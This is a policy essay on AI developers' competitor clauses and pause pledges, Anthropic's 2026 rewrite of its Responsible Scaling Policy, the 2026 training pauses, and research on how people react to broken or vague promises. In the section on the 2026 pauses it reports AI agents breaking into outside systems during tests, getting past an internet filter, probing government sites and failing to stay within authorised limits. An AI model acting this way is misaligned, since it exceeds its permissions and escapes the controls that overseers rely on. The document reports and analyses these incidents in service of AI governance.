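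OpenAI's version applies if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two danger levels in its framework, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It may then adjust its safeguards for that type of risk, but only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

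| | METR, 2023 | Karnofsky, 2024 | Anthropic, before 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Others' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and other remedies have failed | An outsider to the commitments is close to building a more capable model | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
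| Who decides | The developer | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| Proof required | The developer's own belief | None | None specified | "Rigorous" confirmation by OpenAI |
| Notice owed | To employees, board and state authorities | None | Acknowledgement of the overall risk | Public acknowledgement |
| What replaces the safeguard | Continued testing, and work towards limits on all developers | Nothing | A campaign for regulation | Weaker safeguards that still exceed the rival's |
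| How it is restored | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though OpenAI must stay ahead of the rival |

In all four versions, the company that wants the exception decides whether it applies, and no outside body has a veto. The fuller METR wording in Karnofsky's note comes closest to giving one, because the developer would ask the American government for its views.

The lack of any rule for restoring safeguards matters because a rival's lapse may be short. Suppose a rival releases a model with a faulty filter and repairs it a month later. Under most of these clauses, a company that had relaxed its own filter in the meantime could leave it relaxed. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the repaired model's, so it would probably have to restore at least some of what it had removed.

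### Ways round OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions of the four, but critics disliked it from the start. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a sentence about what OpenAI might do if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". That sentence comes from OpenAI's announcement of the change. The clause itself is broader, because it also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. Outsiders can usually see a release, but they would have trouble checking OpenAI's claim about another company's unreleased model.

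The promise to stay more protective than the rival has a similar weakness. OpenAI would have to compare its safeguards with those of a competitor that may keep the details secret. OpenAI's own standard is also loose. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for models at the High level "super vague" and thought it impossible to judge a level of security from the principles OpenAI had listed. OpenAI can easily claim to be more protective if nobody can tell how protective either company is.

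OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient, and considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because a rival's model has already raised the risk. OpenAI would not then have to confirm anything rigorously, announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It promises to publish its reasons for major releases, so readers might notice, but it may summarise or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. A company that sets conditions on a competitor clause should make that clause the only way rivals can affect its safeguards.

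OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its April 2025 framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The framework was still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 document. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after Astra's test results and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another of OpenAI's unreleased models.

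In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It has no competitor clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless OpenAI adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently, and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When releasing it, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the "foundation" of its approach. If OpenAI ever used the older framework's competitor clause, it would therefore also have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable under the newer one.

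### Rivals in the definition of danger

A company's definition of a dangerous model can let rivals affect its safeguards even without a competitor clause. Meta's framework, as METR excerpted it in December 2025, sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival releases a model that enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique and may fall below the threshold. Meta would then have no exception to announce.

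OpenAI avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same however many dangerous models its rivals release. Google DeepMind similarly measures the extra harm from such weapons against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline will seem more artificial as powerful models become common, and a company may then have a real case for an exception. But it will have to make that case openly, because its model will still count as dangerous.

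Google DeepMind has a very general competitor clause. In its February 2025 framework, the company warned that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do much less good if only one company has them. The company did not specify which developers matter, how many must act or which measures could lapse, so readers cannot tell whether the condition has already been met.

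xAI's limit on lying is a fixed score, which a rival's behaviour cannot change. On the other hand, xAI describes its framework as setting out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company that has promised so little hardly needs an exception for competitors.

### When every company has a clause

Competitor clauses look more reasonable when only one company has one. Suppose two developers adopt Karnofsky's short version, and each hears that the other is preparing to drop its commitments and train a larger model. Each could conclude that a developer outside the commitments was about to overtake it. Both could then drop their commitments, and each could later cite the other's departure as proof that it had been right. Anthropic's old clause had some of the same danger, because it could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. A clause that applies only after a release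 would lead to departures more slowly, because one developer would have to release a model before any other could invoke the clause.

OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits this process. If every developer made the same promise and kept it, no company could use the clause to become the least careful in the industry. But they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company, and if that company had almost no safeguards, the promise would require very little.

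The condition that a company must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk is also weaker when several companies use it. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards one after another, and each adds 5% to the existing risk, which it considers too small to matter. The total risk rises by about 28% (1.05^5 ≈ 1.276), although each developer has met the condition as it understands it. They could avoid this by measuring increases from the risk level on a fixed date and sharing a single allowance, which the first company to add 5% would use up.

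Real estimates would be much less precise than 5%, and the company making them would want them to be low. The claim that one more unsafe model adds little risk is most plausible when the rival's model is just as capable, just as easy to obtain and likely to remain available. It is much less plausible when the company's new model is better than the rival's, because a criminal who could use either would choose the more effective one.

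None of this answers METR's worry about a careful developer that stops alone. But the events of 2026 suggest that stopping briefly is less damaging than companies might fear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. OpenAI gave the risks of its own models as the reason and did not ask rivals to stop too. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards.

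OpenAI reported that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These pauses were temporary, and OpenAI could end them whenever it chose, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to wait for years while a careless rival moved ahead. A competitor clause may be justified in that situation, but a company should not need one for a delay of a few weeks.

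### A narrower clause

A company that wants a competitor clause should decide which of the two reasons it is relying on. If it is worried that a rival has made one of its safeguards pointless, it could write:

> If another developer has released a model that gives the public the same dangerous help as ours would, we may relax only the restriction that its release has made useless. An outside assessor must first confirm that the model is available and that relaxing our restriction would add almost nothing to the risk, counting any increase that other companies have caused since 1 January. We will publish the assessor's findings 14 days before we act. We will not use this clause to weaken the security of our model weights or to release capabilities that the other model lacks. We will restore the restriction within 30 days if the other developer withdraws or protects its model. Our permission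 to relax it will end after six months unless the assessor renews it.

The clause applies only when a rival has released a model, because outsiders can test a released model. It also covers one restriction at a time, so the company cannot use a rival's lapse on biological risks to justify weakening its own protections against cyberattacks. A rival that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, so the assessor might keep renewing the exception indefinitely. That would be reasonable as long as the restriction really had become useless.

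A company that fears losing its lead needs an exception closer to METR's version, since it wants to keep developing models that it admits are unsafe. It could improve on METR's wording by promising to tell the public as well, and by listing in advance the alternatives it must try. These might include directly offering the rival a mutual pause and formally asking the government to intervene. As with any escape clause that is hard to invoke, the company would have to apply the same conditions to amending its policy.

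### Promising to help a rival

OpenAI once made almost the opposite promise. In its 2018 Charter, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

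This promise directly addresses the worry about a race, because it removes one of the competitors. OpenAI would also have to help someone else succeed, which is a bigger commitment than pausing. But it would be very hard to show that the condition had been met.

No one can observe a 50% probability, even though the two-year forecast looks like the most precise part of the clause. Whether the rival built AGI within two years would not prove whether its chance had been better than even at the start. OpenAI could also say that it was just as close itself, so the rival was not about to get there first. "Value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" are even harder to judge, as the two companies may disagree about what those words mean. Even the definition of AGI leaves room for argument about which work counts and how much better than humans a system has to be.

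OpenAI would be judging all this when it had most to lose by saying yes. Under the later competitor clause, it instead gains flexibility by finding that a rival has been careless. It could refuse to help a company on the grounds that it is too careless, then cite the same carelessness to justify weakening OpenAI's own safeguards. An outside judge who applied one standard to both questions would make that harder.

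OpenAI could still make the Charter's promise workable by replacing the forecast with observable conditions. It might name a set of tasks and agree to open talks with the first developer whose system completed them, provided that the developer had passed a specified safety audit. A panel chosen in advance could decide whether both conditions were met. OpenAI could no longer judge each case as it arose, and the tasks might turn out to be poor signs of AGI, but other developers would know what they had to do to hold OpenAI to its promise.

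### Doing part of it alone

A company can also separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it will do only if they join in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever other developers did. His other proposals, for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for countries to cooperate, depended on others agreeing.

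The division makes sense because Anthropic might fall far behind its competitors if it slowed down alone, but would not if it let evaluators in. It therefore had little need of a competitor clause for the promise about evaluators. The evaluators could also make an agreement to slow down more likely, because each company would want to know that the others were holding back, and evaluators working inside those companies could check.

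The unconditional part is also much easier to judge, because it depends only on whether the evaluators are at work. Amodei's announcement alone does not show that they are, but Anthropic could show it by publishing their names, the date they started, what they may see and whether they may report problems without its permission. Until Anthropic specifies which companies would have to agree, how much it would slow down if they did, and how anyone would check, the conditional part does not commit it to slowing down.

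## Changing the commitment: Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy included an exception for dangerous competitors, which the company never used. In February 2026, it instead rewrote the policy and removed the pause pledge that the exception qualified. The change is unusually well documented because Anthropic published every version of the policy and its staff argued publicly about the change with people who felt misled.

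### The pledge and the power to change it

Anthropic (2023) announced the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and attached safety and security measures to each. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

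The policy was also openly unfinished. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined ASL-2 for its current models and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". According to GovAI, the first version also committed the company to update the policy regularly. Anthropic had to be able to amend the policy to add the missing levels, but the same power let it rewrite the pledge and the levels it had already defined.

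The first version's escape clause was much narrower. GovAI reports that it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the clause to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards. So Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had always warned readers about rivals describes the later versions better than the first.

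Anthropic's staff tended to emphasise the pledge rather than the company's power to change it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. He says they also told him to hold the company to its thresholds, and that some said Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not.

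Nobody can check private conversations, but there is also public evidence. In 2023 a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the policy.

### Edits as the limits came closer

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Several of these changes loosened a requirement shortly before it would have applied or soon after the company had missed it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed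 a more flexible policy.

In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the commitment to define evaluations for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat groups, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated its ASL-3 protections that May, so the commitment would have fallen due within two months of being dropped. The same version also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, so not every edit weakened the policy.

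Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Previously, the only people the ASL-3 security standard did not have to keep out were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, because the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards.

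Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access in the time available, and he may well be right. But when a company finds that a standard is too strict just before having to meet it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the change is a correction or an excuse.

The old policy also required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all of that work, but admitted that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

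### What version 3.0 changed

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. These were the main changes:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose risks Anthropic cannot reduce to acceptable levels | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
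| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower set at an entry-level researcher's work | Only the higher threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific goals |
| Public accounts of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

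GovAI also noticed that the policy no longer mentioned radiological and nuclear weapons or cyber operations, and that it included no explanation for the change. Cyber operations had never been a full category in the old policy, only a capability Anthropic was assessing.

Anthropic argued, much as METR had in support of a competitor clause, that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead. But Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". If so, the company may not yet have had grounds to use its competitor clause, and it amended the policy to remove the commitment before the circumstances meant to excuse it from pausing had occurred.

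The recommendations to the industry are still demanding. For example, once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls that its own chief executive could not bypass. However, it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

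GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals had none. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company unsure what its rivals are doing would have kept the strong safeguards under the old policy, but does not have to adopt them under the new one.

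Some conditions of the old competitor clause survive as reporting duties. If Anthropic decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with those of the other companies in its Risk Report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

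### The version now in force

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, which means one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
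- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the other companies with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

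Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. Karnofsky says this part of the policy signals intentions and has little upside or downside. Its scope also depends on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company keeps revising. Reaching the threshold requires AI progress at about double its normal pace, or a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarifies that steady progress does not count as doubling, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If Anthropic makes the threshold harder to reach, it also narrows its remaining commitments to delay.

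In April, after readers found the text unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The current version says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. GovAI could not tell whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections.

### Karnofsky's defence

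Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He cared more about getting companies to work urgently on safeguards.

He thinks the old policy achieved part of this. It led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

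Karnofsky thought the next targets were unachievable. Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years it would build models that required this. He saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would amount to a pause. Staff could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive. The same requirements created the pressure he recalled to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

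Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little to the danger of biological and chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. Karnofsky expects this zone to be wide. He thinks a company that paused alone on entering it would look alarmist and would encourage its rivals without persuading any government to act.

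Karnofsky gives similar reasons for not waiting to use the escape clause, though he says that waiting would not obviously have been wrong. He expected nobody to react when Anthropic invoked the clause, whereas many people imagined that it would cause public alarm. Other developers would then learn that they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. While Anthropic waited, its staff would also have had two conflicting plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around the old requirements.

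The grey zone is a good reason not to expect a pause to change other people's minds, but a weaker reason to go ahead. A company that must show its model is safe has to stop in the grey zone, while one that must stop only once someone has shown the model is dangerous can continue, perhaps for years. The old pledge put the burden of proof on the company, as British safety law does. Karnofsky's argument shows how demanding that rule would have been, but the demands come from taking the uncertainty seriously.

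### The critics

Habryka agreed that the old security targets were unachievable. He says he told Anthropic's employees so at the time, but they dismissed his view and suggested he defer to people with more experience in computer security. He thought the company would eventually have to change the commitments or destroy itself. But he objects to how the company had used the commitments until then, and he considers the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

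He also describes people who relied on them. Some told him that America had to build powerful AI before China did. When he replied that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how hard it was to prevent theft.

Habryka estimates, from impression alone, that about 60% of the AI safety field's people and money went into plans based on conditional commitments. Karnofsky and a commenter from METR disputed this, partly because research on testing models for dangerous abilities began earlier and has other uses. The conversations about China describe a more specific kind of reliance.

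Habryka cited Hubinger's 2023 comments as an example of what employees used to say. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a claim about the policy's contents, not discussing whether Anthropic might change it, and that the policy's conditions for pausing were clear, "right in the text". Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

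Hubinger is right that the text stated the conditions. But the critic in 2023 had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and answering that required saying that the company could change them. Hubinger also said people should now expect less from such policies, because he had always thought their value depended on their becoming regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

Other critics welcomed the early announcement, since Anthropic could have changed the policy quietly just before a release, but still wanted the company to lose some trust. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, which makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He would rather people asked only whether the new version was better. But that disapproval is a large part of what discourages a company from abandoning a voluntary commitment. If readers judged each change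 only on its merits, a company would lose nothing by making a popular promise and then replacing it with a sensible policy just before the promise became burdensome.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first reacted negatively to the new policy, mainly because dropping the pledge made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after looking closely at the Risk Reports and Roadmap. They also had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought the old escape clause had made every commitment conditional in principle.

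They still had reservations because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

### Was the change right, and was it a breach?

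GovAI makes the best case for the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the pledge and offer something else, which GovAI thinks was better than the other two options.

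The best reply is that Anthropic could have kept a smaller pledge. It could have promised to pause if its existing protections stopped working, or to pause for at most three months at a given threshold while outsiders examined the evidence. Karnofsky believes that some circumstances would justify a unilateral pause and has a private document describing them, but he doubts that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. That doubt is a reason for caution about pledges covering distant dangers, but it is less persuasive for protections that already exist and that Anthropic knows how to test. The company was probably right to drop targets it could not reach, but it has not explained why it couldn't attach a pause to those it had already reached.

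Even if the change was right, it may have broken a promise. In Anthropic's defence, the text always allowed amendments, the company gave notice, and by its own assessment it had not gone ahead with any model that the pledge would have stopped. Critics can answer that giving notice is enough to withdraw a statement of intention but not a promise, and that a company lets people down as soon as it announces that it won't keep its promise.

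Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on who is complaining. Someone who only read the policy could see that Anthropic was able to amend it. But if an employee told someone to rely on the thresholds, that person received a further assurance and has a good claim that Anthropic broke it. Habryka is an awkward example because he predicted the change. On theories that base promises on expectation, his claim is weaker than that of people who believed the commitment would hold.

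The original policy was misleading, although that does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Anthropic can say that it published every version, including the escape clause and the power to amend. But GovAI found the clause in a footnote, while Anthropic presented the pause to the British government as a headline commitment that it was adopting unilaterally. GovAI, which supports the change on balance, says that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. Anthropic could have prevented it by adding one sentence beside the pledge: "Our board may withdraw this commitment if it decides that pausing alone would do more harm than good."

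### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of such a policy. By the end of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped part of their work.

OpenAI was the first to pause. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. It then paused training for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* dates the restart of OpenAI's largest planned run to 28 August.

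Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised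 limits in internal tests.

| What stopped | What prompted it | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Possibly |
| Anthropic's tests and some training, August | Apparently its models' breaches of three organisations | No, under its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use, September | An agent's escape from internet controls, or its agents' probing of government sites | Possibly |
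| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's failure to stay within its authorised limits | Possibly, depending on how OpenAI judged the risk |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule may have influenced both training pauses. But OpenAI did not place Astra at that level until 1 September, after it had restarted the largest run, so the rule does not neatly explain the August pause. OpenAI's newer governance framework, which applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, forbids releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

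Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company's pause. The policy requires a delay in only two situations, both concerning automated research, and its thresholds no longer mention cyber operations. The old pledge might not have required a pause either, since cyber operations had never been one of its full categories.

Both companies stopped for a few weeks after their models broke into real systems, though only one had a rule that might have applied. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the wording of the rules, but two companies are too few to settle it. The incidents also took both companies out of Karnofsky's grey zone, at least for this danger, because nobody could still call the harm hypothetical.

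His prediction still holds in its narrow form, since no company is known to have paused for long because its policy required it. The broader claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone looks too strong, at least for partial pauses of a few weeks, though the old security targets might have required pauses of years.

A written commitment could still have improved these pauses by specifying how they should end. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so outsiders had to take its word that the safeguards were adequate. A company could instead promise to stop the type of training or testing involved if one of its models breaks into an outside system, and to resume only when a named assessor confirms that the cause has been fixed. This would avoid much of the trouble with the 2023 pledge, because a break-in is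 easier to establish than a dangerous capability and the company can usually fix the cause. But it would not protect against dangers that cause a catastrophe the first time they occur.

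## How customers, investors, employees and the public respond

An AI developer that drops a safety commitment usually pays no fine. The main penalty is that it may lose customers, investors, staff or public goodwill. Experiments and the experience of other industries give some idea of how large these losses are.

### Broken promises and vague ones

People mind a broken promise when they can see that it was broken. Chicago Booth Review's *You Are a Work in Progress* describes an experiment from a 2014 paper by Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley. Sixty students earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, and each had a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers had secretly told some partners to solve ten, others five and others fifteen. Students were less happy when their partner solved only five, and thought the partner had made less effort. But students whose partners solved fifteen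 were no happier than those whose partners solved ten, and did not notice the extra work.

*Why businesses should work to keep their promises*, in Chicago Booth Review, reports ratings from the same research that follow this pattern. On a scale from −5 to 5, people rated their happiness at about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after an exceeded one. A company whose customers react like this has a reason to promise little, since doing more than it promised earns no extra credit. But the students could check the promise by counting puzzles, whereas a commitment such as "we aim to reduce risk to an acceptable level" gives readers nothing to count.

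People can also use vague wording to hide bad news without lying. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, had pairs of people decide whether to contribute to a joint project whose value was low, middling or high. The leader knew the value, chose first and could send a message about it. The follower saw both the choice and the message, but not the value. When the value was middling, each earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. A follower who knew the value was middling could earn 100 by letting the leader contribute alone, so the leader had a reason to hide the value.

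When leaders could send only precise messages, they misreported a middling value in more than 70% of cases, most often by calling it high. When they could also be vague, the share who contributed and called it high fell from 43% to 18%. Many said the value was "middling or high" or sent a blank message. Followers should have been able to tell from this that the value was probably not high, because leaders who knew it was high usually said so plainly. Yet when the leader contributed, followers also contributed after 71% of the "middling or high" messages and 79% of the blank ones, which was not significantly different from the 87% after messages that claimed a high value.

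The followers' trust did them little harm, because hiding a middling value helped the pair cooperate. Readers who trust a vague safety policy could lose much more. A company with a firm plan can usually describe it precisely, so vague wording is a warning, and the experiment suggests that many readers will miss it. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) likewise found that vagueness benefited senders because it fooled less sophisticated receivers. When senders had to be precise, their messages were easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything. A rule against vague safety commitments might therefore lead companies to make fewer commitments.

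Some readers are more alert than these volunteers, such as the GovAI analysts who noticed that Anthropic's policy no longer included cyber operations. Vague or misleading wording may also lose its advantage once somebody exposes it. In experiments reported by PsyPost, negotiators who misled people using only true statements considered themselves more ethical than liars, but the people they had deceived judged them just as harshly as liars once they found out.

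### Choosing not to know

Uncertainty can affect managers as well as readers. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber let people either take $6 and leave a stranger $1 or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. According to Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, 74% chose the even split.

In another version, a coin toss had decided whether to swap the stranger's payments. If they were swapped, taking $6 would be best for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but about half did not. Among all participants for whom taking $6 would actually hurt the stranger, only 37% chose the even split.

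Larson and Capra repeated the experiment to check whether people had just been too lazy or impatient to click. They recruited 54 students, half of whom made the choices. Each of these had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments. The share choosing the even split fell from 78% when everyone knew the payments to 22% when they could avoid knowing. The sample was small. Even the researchers could not tell who had chosen what, so people seem to use ignorance as an excuse even when their reputation is not at stake.

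An if-then commitment gives managers the same excuse of ignorance if they decide when to test, because a developer that has not tested its model for a dangerous capability does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Unlike a student with six dollars, a board would need several people to agree not to look, but it also has far more money at stake. The commitment should therefore set a date for the test and treat a missing result as a failed one.

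### Leaders who back down

A president's public threat is closer to a company's public pledge. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether the public penalises a leader who threatens another country and then backs down. He found a penalty across a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the leader had escalated the dispute further before backing down.

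A company that makes a safety pledge says it will hold back, so the pledge is more like a president's promise to stay out of a war than a threat to enter one. *Backing Out or Backing In?* tested both kinds of statement in a survey experiment. The president lost support either way, but lost less for entering a conflict he had promised to avoid than for failing to carry out a threat. If the public judges companies similarly, it will punish a broken pledge of restraint relatively mildly.

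A leader can reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining the decision. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that the public was more forgiving when a president said that new information had changed his mind. The explanation may not need to contain any information. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. A company that drops a pledge can similarly say that keeping it would have made the world less safe, and some of its audience will probably accept this without asking for evidence.

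These surveys probably overstate what a company would lose. Every respondent learned of the breach from the survey, while most customers of an AI developer never hear that it has changed its policy. Disapproving of a president in a survey also takes no effort, but a customer who leaves has to find another supplier.

### The chemical industry's promise

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded to these threats to its members' reputation in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

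According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme listed more than 100 management practices but left each company to choose its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have met it with a very small reduction. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

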